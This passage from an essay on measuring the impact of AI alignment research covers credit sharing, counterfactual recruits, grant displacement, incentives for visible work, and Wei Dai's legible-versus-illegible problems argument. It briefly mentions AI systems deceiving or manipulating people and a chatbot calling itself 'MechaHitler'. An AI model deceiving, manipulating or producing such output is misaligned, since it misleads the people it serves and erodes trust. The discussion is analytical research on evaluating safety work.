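Whitfield does divide the credit in another case, where one organization persuades a donor to pledge and another keeps the donor giving for decades. If a partner organization claimed the full $15,000 for obtaining the pledge, Giving What We Can would count the same donations again when it supported the donor afterwards. Whitfield therefore recommends $10,000 for obtaining a pledge and $5,000 for supporting it, but describes these figures as subjective and chosen mainly to create sensible incentives. A similar split would suit a case where a paper attracts a student to the field and a supervisor keeps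 the student there.

The evaluation also avoids double-counting pledges by valuing them once at signing and once as the money arrives, then averaging the two values. For alignment, this would mean counting either a recruit's expected career when they join or their research as it appears, but not adding the two.

Some of the evaluation's survey methods would improve AI safety programmes' alumni surveys. Whitfield assumed that Giving What We Can had half as much influence on people who didn't answer as on those who did, or a quarter as much in the sceptical estimate. These fractions are guesses, but they are better than assuming the two groups are alike. The largest donors were surveyed separately. The two respondents who gave more than $1 million a year both said that Giving What We Can had made no difference, so the evaluation left out everyone who gave that much.

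The same pattern could badly distort an estimate for recruits. Suppose nine recruits do one research-year each and would have had a 50% chance of joining without a programme. A tenth does 11 research-years and would have had a 90% chance. The average counterfactual share per person is 46%, and applying it to all 20 research-years gives an impact of 9.2 research-years. Multiplying each recruit's research-years by their own share gives only 5.6, because the most productive recruit would very likely have joined anyway.

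### Shared rules for several organizations

Savoie wanted organizations to calculate their impact in similar ways and publish their methods. Whitfield (2025), in *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*, offers a template that partly meets this goal. Each organization enters how much money it raised, the share of that money that would not have been given without it, how effective the recipients are, its costs, and what its staff could otherwise have achieved. For every uncertain input, the organization gives an expected and a conservative figure and explains its reasons.

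The toolkit recommends that organizations without their own survey data use the counterfactual share found by similar organizations. It lists expected shares of 26% to 50% and conservative shares of 17% to 20%. Estimates differ even for pledges to a single organization, with Giving What We Can estimating 30% and an outside evaluator 50%. Training programmes for alignment researchers have no such list, since every programme that reports a counterfactual relies on its own participants' guesses.

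The template also has a "discount for overlap", which removes donations already counted as part of a pledge. This prevents double-counting within one organization's report, but it doesn't resolve competing claims by Giving What We Can and GiveWell to credit for the same donor.

Staff time should be counted separately because good fundraisers could often do other useful work. Whitfield suggests assuming that they could earn twice as much elsewhere and would donate half of it, which makes the lost donations equal to their current salary. For a training programme, the larger loss may be the research its mentors would otherwise have done. If mentoring a cohort takes two research-years, the programme should subtract the value of that research from its total.

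### Money from a common budget

Money raised for a good project can end up paying for something else. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, deals with this by treating funders who want to do the most good as one person with one budget. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) gives the example of a charity that can use $100, which a large donor is ready to provide in full. If a small donor gives the charity $50 first, it still ends up with $100, and the large donor has $50 to spend elsewhere. The small donor's impact is whatever the large donor achieves with that $50.

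In this model, the common budget pays for the best projects first. The bar is the value per dollar of the best project left unfunded. An outsider's donation to any project above the bar is worth only as much as the bar, because it frees money for the next project in line. A donation to a project below the bar, which the funders would not have supported, is worth what that project achieves.

Suppose a fundraiser brings in M dollars for each dollar it spends, and the recipients are r times as good as the bar. If r is at least 1, the fundraiser is worth supporting whenever M is at least 1. If r is below 1, r × M has to be at least 1. For example, a fundraiser that brings in $3 for each dollar it spends, for recipients half as good as the bar, is worth supporting because r × M is 1.5.

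Adjustments for quality and staff time can shrink a large multiplier. In Flynn-Do's example, an organization spends $10 to raise $100, a gross multiplier of 10. The recipients are on average 57% as good as the best ones, and accounting for the cost of staff time reduces the multiplier to 42% of what it would otherwise be. The adjusted multiplier is 10 × 0.57 × 0.42 = 2.4.

Flynn-Do treats replacements unusually, counting a fundraiser's donations as counterfactual even if the same funders would otherwise have paid to create a similar one, since the replacement would have cost about as much. But if two existing fundraisers approach the same people, and hearing from either is enough to make them donate, the later one gets no credit. Strictly, the first gets none either if the second would have reached the same donors, as with the two papers in case (b).

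This distinction is useful for research. The field would lose little without a paper if a similar one were already available, but it would lose at least a year if somebody had to spend that long writing the similar one.

Real funders don't behave like one person. Flynn-Do notes that they disagree about which projects are best, that some opportunities are open to only some of them, and that a first grant can attract further money instead of replacing it. The model also assumes that money from outside the group would otherwise have done almost no good. Founders Pledge thought its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so it published broad categories instead of exact multipliers.

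Alignment funding only partly fits the model. Coefficient Giving provides much of the money, which makes the assumption of a common budget more realistic. However, it does not fund some categories of work, so a donation to one of those is unlikely to free any of its money.

### A worked estimate for one paper

Suppose a paper describes a new way to test models for deception. An evaluator finds eight researchers who name it as a reason they joined the field. Each will do 5 research-years, for a total of 40. All eight also needed a training programme.

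The evaluator asks the eight people what else might have persuaded them. A similar paper came out at about the same time, and on average they give a 40% chance that it would not have persuaded them on its own. This paper was therefore necessary to persuade an expected 3.2 of the eight (8 × 0.4).

The paper's gross credit is all 40 research-years. Its counterfactual impact is 16 research-years (3.2 recruits × 5 years each), because the other recruits would have come anyway. The programme's counterfactual impact is the full 40, because none of the recruits would have come without it.

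The Shapley values come from two simpler problems. For the 3.2 recruits, who account for 16 research-years, the paper and the programme were both necessary and get 8 each. The 4.8 recruits account for 24 research-years. They needed the programme and either paper, as in case (c), so the programme gets two thirds, or 16, and each paper gets a sixth, or 4. Adding the two parts gives:

| Research-years | Gross claim | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
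|---|---|---|---|
| This paper | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Training programme | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Similar paper | 0 to 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 80 to 104 | 56 | 40 |

The gross credit claimed for the similar paper depends on whether the 4.8 recruits also name it. Only the Shapley values add up to the work the recruits will do.

The paper's 12 research-years already reflect the existence of the similar paper. Without any substitute, the paper would have shared all 40 research-years equally with the programme and received 20, which is 8 more. An evaluator who reduced the 12 again, because the paper was necessary for only 40% of the recruits, would get 12 × 0.4 = 4.8, which is too low because it adjusts for the similar paper twice.

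If every contributor made the same mistake, the programme would still be credited with 24 research-years, this paper with 4.8 and the similar paper with none. The credits would add up to 28.8, leaving 11.2 research-years of real work uncredited. Evaluators should use 16 to measure the difference the paper made and 12 to divide the credit.

Separately, the evaluator can legitimately discount for what the recruits would otherwise have done. If they would have done other useful work worth 20% as much, their move into alignment adds 32 research-years instead of 40. The evaluator should apply this discount before dividing the credit. The discount lowers the paper's counterfactual impact to 12.8 and its Shapley value to 9.6.

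The correction could be much larger. If the recruits would have joined a year later without either paper, and their careers would otherwise have been the same, only 1 of each person's 5 research-years depends on the papers. The same is true if the programme was full and each recruit took the place of an applicant who would have done 4 research-years of equal quality. In either case, the paper's counterfactual impact falls from 16 to 3.2. An evaluator should check for both possibilities before arguing about how to share the credit.

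### The $3 million grant

After reading the paper, a funder gives $3 million to a team that wants to develop the method further. The money comes from the funder's existing budget for AI safety and would otherwise have paid for work 80% as valuable. The gain is:

$3 million × (1 − 0.8) = $0.6 million

The grant therefore does as much additional good as giving the team $0.6 million without reducing funding for anything else. Reporting the full $3 million would overstate the gain fivefold.

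Small errors in the 80% figure change the result considerably. If the other work was 90% as valuable, the gain is $0.3 million. If it was 10% more valuable than the team's work, the grant caused a loss equivalent to $0.3 million. A funder who moves money towards a topic because of one impressive paper could easily cause such a loss.

The gain also depends on the source of the money. If the paper persuaded someone who would otherwise have spent the $3 million on a holiday home, nearly all of it is a gain. If another safety funder had been about to give the team the same grant, the gain depends on what that funder does with its money instead.

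The $0.6 million figure assumes that the funder would not have made the grant without the paper. If there was a 50% chance that the funder would have made the same grant anyway, the expected gain is $0.3 million.

### Separate lines for separate effects

A report on the paper should list its effects separately, because they rest on very different evidence. Suppose one AI company has also adopted the test, which saves its safety team an estimated 3 research-years of developing its own. The evaluator could then report:

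| Effect | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: research-years saved at the company | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Indirect, through people: counterfactual research-years | 1.6 | 16 | 24 |
| Indirect, through money: gain from the $3 million grant | −$0.3 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Indirect, through credibility | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| For dividing credit only: Shapley value in research-years | 1.9 | 12 | 14.7 |

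The low figure for people assumes that the paper was necessary for 20% of the recruits and that 1 of each person's 5 research-years depended on the papers, while the high figure assumes 60% and all 5 years. The range for money assumes that the displaced work was anywhere from 10% better than the team's work to half as good. The direct effect is the hardest to estimate, and its range is based on a guess about how long the company would have taken to build a test that worked as well.

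The evaluator in this example gives no number for credibility because they know only that two officials mentioned the paper. Entering zero would imply that the effect had been measured and found to be absent. A short description of who mentioned the paper, and whether any decision changed, is more useful. The evaluator should also list possible harms that are equally indirect, such as recruits who later work on making AI more powerful.

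The Shapley value is on a separate line because it covers the same recruits as the counterfactual figure, and adding 12 and 16 together would count them twice. Its range is also narrower at the top because the formula gives the paper some credit even for recruits who would have come without it. The range is narrower because of this rule for sharing credit, not because the evidence is better.

The people and the money may overlap too. If a research-year costs $300,000, the $3 million grant pays for ten of them. If the team uses it to hire some of the eight recruits, the grant could be paying for up to a quarter of their 40 research-years, which are already counted. The evaluator should find out whom the team hired before converting the $0.6 million into two research-years and adding it to the 16.

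The low column is also less likely than it looks. As Whitfield points out about Giving What We Can's sceptical estimate, combining cautious choices for every input assumes that the evaluator was wrong about everything in the same direction. The same applies to the high column. Simulating the inputs together, allowing for which ones are likely to be wrong at the same time, gives a better range for the total than adding up the columns.

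## Whether indirect credit favours visible work over important work

An evaluator can count the recruits and grants that follow an alignment paper within a year or two, often long before anyone can tell whether the paper has made an AI system safer. If funders reward both effects but can count only the first, researchers have a reason to shift their time towards attracting recruits and grants.

### Jobs with several tasks

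*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. One of its main examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrow skills on the test. The model shows that the critics can be right even if the test measures those narrow skills well.

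In the model, an employer hires someone to do several tasks. The worker decides how much effort to put into each, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure, x, of some of the results. The employer pays:

wage = α × x + β

Here β is a fixed salary and α is the rate of the bonus. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a higher bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a researcher divides a five-day week between research and publicity, such as talks, demonstrations and interviews. Each day of research produces one unit of value. Each day of publicity adds another unit for every day of research, because more people use the results. A week with r days of research and p days of publicity therefore produces r × (1 + p) units. The best split is three days of research and two of publicity, which produces 3 × 3 = 9 units. Five days of research produce 5 units, and five days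 of publicity produce nothing, because there are no results to publicize.

If the researcher has a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the week is divided, the funder can ask for the best split. Once the funder adds a bonus for publicity, however small, the researcher earns most by spending the whole week on publicity, and the value of the work falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that when one task is essential and impossible to measure, and the worker can move effort freely between tasks, the best contract pays no bonus.

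Most researchers care about their results, which makes the effect less extreme. Suppose this one values each unit at $100 of personal income:

| Bonus per day of publicity | Research days chosen | Publicity days chosen | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| $200 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| $400 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| $600 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A bonus below $100 changes nothing, so a modest reward for recruitment may be harmless when researchers are well motivated.

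Rewarding visible work can even help if it makes the other work easier. Suppose the funder can measure visible work exactly and can't measure the rest at all. The best bonus rate is then:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more visible work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder extra visible work makes it to do more unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how much harder unmeasured work gets as a researcher does more of it. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If the two kinds of work compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate of reward for visible work is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If they help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 5. A press tour mostly takes time away from research. Building a public demonstration of a model's failure may teach the researcher something about the failure, so a funder has more reason to reward it.

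Alignment researchers are more often rewarded with grants, jobs and admiration than with cash bonuses, but these rewards can have the same effect. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described employees' wish to be appreciated as a key driver of behaviour inside firms and warned that it may lead to pandering. A funder that pays only fixed salaries could still distort research by praising whichever papers attract the most attention.

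### Evidence from other sciences

The shift towards visible work can happen without anyone choosing it cynically. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) describes how methods that produce more papers spread because the people who use them do better in their careers. It argues that people will exploit any measure used to reward scientists if that is easier than improving their research. It also acknowledges that many scientists use rigorous methods anyway, and that many hiring and grant committees try to judge quality.

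*Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) found that career pressure to produce papers and citations affects what astronomers study and leads them to split their research into smaller publications, though some of the collaborations that the system encouraged improved the work. New ideas may be at a particular disadvantage. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. It also warns that automation lets researchers adapt to such rewards faster.

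Other evidence suggests that the trade-off is weaker than the theory implies. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) found that scientists who published more also did better work on average. But a comparison between people can't show how one person's work changes when the rewards change, since able scientists may simply publish more and do better work. According to the study, research evaluation in Italy also did not yet affect funding, so the study couldn't test what happens when evaluation does affect it. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) argues that researchers can list more papers without their work getting worse. They might share authorship, for example, which would make paper counts less informative.

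### The argument about Lightcone's offices

In 2023, a dispute broke out over how much alignment research is already done for appearances. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, was closing a Berkeley office it had opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* explains the decision by reproducing internal staff messages. In one from October 2022, Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, claimed that "a really substantial fraction" of people doing alignment research mainly wanted to "make AI Alignment seem legit".

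Habryka thought this made good people feel deceived. It also led researchers to argue about the secondary effects of a piece of research instead of asking whether it revealed anything true and useful about aligning AI. Habryka also worried that growing the field might be doing net harm, partly by feeding the AI race.

In the comments on the post, Thomas Larsen, an alignment researcher, replied that most of the field was just trying to make progress, including Redwood Research, Anthropic's interpretability team and most independent researchers. Larsen guessed that 10–20% of the field was trying to make alignment look legitimate, and said that most of those people were open about it.

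Habryka put the split at about 70 to 30 the other way, measured by funding and full-time staff. Habryka, who had helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought Larsen's list understated how many of the fund's grantees had a plan close to making the field look legitimate. Habryka also put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category.

Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind, called this "pretty wild". Shah agreed that a good deal of the work there, especially Shah's own, aimed to make alignment look legitimate, and defended doing so. But Shah estimated that such work took up only about 10% of two alignment teams' effort, down from about 20% during a project that collected examples of AI systems competently pursuing the wrong goal.

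Habryka remembered Shah saying that basically all of Shah's work, and most of the work of Shah's colleagues, was about convincing others that the problem was real. Shah thought the remark was probably about the one project and the people on it. Habryka accepted this as the most likely explanation but was still confused about some points.

Part of the disagreement was about what to count. Shah's percentages measured effort, whereas Habryka was asking about motives. Shah's estimate for motives was somewhere between 10% and 50%. Another commenter suggested that Habryka was also counting more people as part of the field, such as grant recipients who went on to a PhD without doing any alignment research.

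"Legit" was ambiguous too. One participant said that making the field legit could mean explaining to other AI researchers why alignment matters, or making the field feel high-status so that its members feel secure and important. Habryka meant both, and thought the first was reasonable but could easily turn into the second. Another commenter cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an attempt to tie AI risk to concerns that people already accepted. The commenter thought such efforts had backfired wherever they avoided the most uncomfortable parts of the subject, because they made it easier for companies to tell false stories about how much they cared.

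All of these percentages are guesses, several of them about other people's motives, so we can't use them to tell whether 15% or 70% is closer to the truth. Motives also matter less to an evaluator than the dispute suggests. Shah's team could learn something useful from a project designed to persuade colleagues, and someone who sincerely wants to solve alignment can spend years on a method that doesn't work. Even if every researcher is sincere, funders who prefer visible results will end up with a field that produces them.

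### Wei Dai's argument

Favouring visible problems may do more than waste effort. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai argues that it can be harmful:

1. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while safety problems that they understand remain open.
2. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward.
3. An earlier release leaves less time to solve problems that leaders don't understand, and those problems won't stop them.

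Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai's example of a problem that AI companies understand is AI helping terrorists build biological weapons. Obscure problems are harder to illustrate, because people who can't see why a problem matters will tend to dismiss the example. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists some, including the possibility that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values, and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it.

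The most common objection was that leaders may release a system despite known safety problems. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only the problems that would delay a release. The logic then holds, but the argument applies to fewer problems, perhaps very few.

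Another commenter made a similar point about Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how the model should behave was mediocre. If so, Carlsmith's work on that document would make the model safer without speeding up its release. The commenter also argued that problems are easier to solve once they are more visible because researchers can reproduce them in experiments, so the best time to work on a problem may be when everyone can see it.

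Dai anticipated an objection based on Paul Christiano's defence of training on human feedback. The objection is that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem, such as aligning today's models, before they can tackle an obscure one, such as aligning far more capable systems. Dai responded by asking whether there were even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

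John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distrusted any argument against improving something on the grounds that other people will react badly. But Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's conclusion for a different reason. Wentworth argued that the ways people solve visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and the main example was also training on human feedback.

### Crediting a paper on a visible problem

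Dai's argument affects how much credit a paper should get for its recruits. Suppose a visible problem will take 100 research-years to solve and an obscure one will take 60. Twenty researchers are working on the visible problem and five on the obscure one. A paper then brings in five more people. The table shows how much work each problem has received by the time of release:

| | Leaders wait until the visible problem is solved | Leaders release after four years regardless |
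|---|---|---|
| No paper | Release after 5 years; visible 100, obscure 25 | Visible 80, obscure 20 |
| Five recruits join the visible problem | Release after 4 years; visible 100, obscure 20 | Visible 100, obscure 20 |
| Five recruits join the obscure problem | Release after 5 years; visible 100, obscure 50 | Visible 80, obscure 40 |

If leaders wait, a paper that draws people to the visible problem could be credited with 20 research-years (five recruits for four years). Yet the obscure problem gets five fewer research-years than it would have without the paper, and the total work done before release falls from 125 research-years to 120. If leaders release after four years regardless, the same recruits finish the visible problem, which would otherwise have been only four fifths solved. Whether the paper helps or harms therefore depends on how leaders behave, which an evaluator can't learn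 by counting recruits.

Suppose a different paper attracts nobody but convinces leaders that the obscure problem is real. If leaders delay release until both problems are solved, and researchers can switch freely between them, the original 25 people will finish in 160 ÷ 25 = 6.4 years. This is why Dai considers making an obscure problem legible "almost as good as solving it". The paper would have a large indirect effect without bringing in recruits or money.

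The example exaggerates how easily people can change topics and assumes that a later release has no downside. It also treats a problem as either visible or obscure. Dai acknowledges that this is a simplification, and infers that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders understand the problem, so researchers should be ready to move on. One reader objected that people usually come to understand a problem gradually, and that partly solving it may help them understand it.

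An evaluator who accepts Dai's argument should credit a paper for revealing a problem, and separately for the recruits who later come to solve it. The relevance weights in the QARY model could represent Dai's view only if some of them were negative. Negative weights seem too strong as a general rule, because they require confidence that leaders would otherwise have waited. A more cautious evaluator could report the value of the recruits twice, once assuming that leaders would have waited and once assuming that they would not.

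### The case for visible work

Outsiders can check visible work. If a team reports that a model deceives its users in a test, another team can repeat it. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post, who had given up income to work on neglected problems, asked how anyone could tell which people working on obscure problems were achieving something and which were wasting their time. Another feared that the argument would lead scarce researchers into fruitless topics, and suspected that many neglected problems were neglected for good reason. A funder who stopped rewarding visible results would have to rely more on reputation, which researchers can also cultivate for its own sake.

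Persuading people may also be the main benefit of some research. A few years before the Lightcone dispute, Shah argued that knowing how to align AI is no use if the people building it ignore the solution, and that present research helps establish whom they should consult. Persuasion matters even more in Dai's argument, where leaders' understanding is what holds back a dangerous release.

A paper can gain this kind of visibility without solving a problem. One reader of Dai's post pointed out that if attacks on AI safeguards keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the results could support more cautious policies. A paper that shows a popular safeguard to be weak might therefore do more good than one that patches it well enough to reassure a company's executives. Both could attract the same number of citations and applicants, so an evaluator should look for the decisions each paper changed,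 such as a delayed release, a new requirement or a changed test.

Some problems may never become clear enough for this to work. Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining every problem on the list to the people who need to understand it, and suggested that convincing leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see might be more effective. Research that did this would be even harder to credit, because it would make leaders more cautious in general rather than about any specific problem.

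### What citations and research methods show

Data on AI papers give some idea of what attention measures reward. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022:

| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Other funders | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
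| None reported | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

An evaluator who used citations to estimate how many people a paper had influenced would therefore give a typical company-funded paper about twice as much credit as one with other funding. The company-funded papers may be better, but they may also benefit from well-known authors, more computing power or the popularity of a company's software tools. Gnewuch and colleagues note that a high citation count isn't necessarily a sign of excellence.

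The relationship is also weaker than they suggest. They interpret a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as explaining 13.3% of the variance, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. These percentages seem to come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. This method therefore sets a different citation threshold for each group, so the two percentages aren't comparable and the medians are better evidence.

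The study shows only that citation counts differ a lot between groups for reasons that may have little to do with importance. It can't show that citations lead evaluators to overrate alignment research at companies, because it doesn't separate safety papers from the rest and it ends in 2022.

Silva and Oduro's data on conference papers do cover safety research. According to *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% of the 2,182 safety papers used automated metrics, while 1.1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Most of the papers (72%) were about interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, or training methods for alignment. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

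A preference for work that researchers can finish quickly and score with a number would produce this pattern. But automated metrics are standard throughout machine learning, and 68.5% of the AI ethics papers in the same data used them. Some of the missing topics, such as deception and biological weapons, are also among the easiest to explain to officials, so they should have been more common if researchers were mainly chasing public attention. A preference for work that conference reviewers reward fits the pattern better than a preference for work that impresses governments.

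The data also come only from titles and abstracts, so they would miss a human study mentioned only in the main text. The study didn't cover company reports or forums, where much of the work on scheming and dangerous capabilities appears. A count of papers can't show which topics matter most or why researchers chose them.

### Possible remedies

A funder could ask two reviewers to read a paper without the authors' names, citation counts or press coverage, and record how much they think its methods would help to make an AI system safer. They would see the number of recruits and grants only after that. This stops popularity from influencing the estimate of the direct effect, though it works less well if the paper is already famous. It also doesn't remove the reviewers' own preferences, including the bias against novelty found in the experiment on research proposals.

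Another option is to cap the share of credit from indirect effects. Suppose paper A has a direct effect worth 2 research-years and an indirect effect worth 16, while paper B has 6 and 3. Without a cap, A gets 18 and B gets 9. If indirect credit can't exceed direct credit, A gets 4 and B still gets 9. The cap reduces the reward for publicity. Under the several-task model, this is the right change when visible work competes with research.

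But under a cap, a paper whose only effect was to convince an official that a problem was real gets no credit. A cap also encourages researchers to exaggerate their direct effects. It is better suited to deciding who gets a bonus or a prize than to estimating impact. An impact estimate should still include all 16 research-years of A's indirect effect if the evidence supports them.

Evaluators can also weight recruits by what they go on to do. Suppose one paper attracts ten people, eight to a crowded topic with a weight of 0.2 and two to a neglected topic with a weight of 1. Its weighted total is 3.6, while a paper that attracts only four people, all to the neglected topic, scores 4. Weighting corrects the bias better than a cap does, because it still gives credit for bringing in people who do important work. But the weights are hard to choose, and informed people disagree enormously about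 them, as the QARY model showed. If the people who set the weights also find obscure problems hard to understand, the weights will reproduce the bias.

Waiting several years provides better evidence about both the recruits and the research. In LessWrong's yearly review, users judge posts at least a year after publication, and the site then prominently displays the best fifty or so. According to a notice on the Lightcone post, the hope is that the review will reflect lasting value better than early votes do, and accurate market predictions of its results could improve incentives now, since authors could benefit from good work before the review takes place.

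A delayed vote can still reward fame, because people are more likely to remember a post that was popular at the time. A review by people who have tried to use the research would be more informative. Delay is also a problem when the field changes quickly, because a funder who waits five years to find out which papers mattered may learn the answer after AI systems have taken over much of the work. An early estimate with a planned correction is therefore more useful than waiting for certainty.

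Employers can change jobs as well as measurements. In their several-task model, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. An alignment organization could pay a recruiter partly by results and keep its researchers on fixed salaries. The researchers would need the right to correct what the recruiter says about their work, since someone paid for each applicant has a reason to oversell it. Mentoring is harder to separate because the researchers have to do it themselves.
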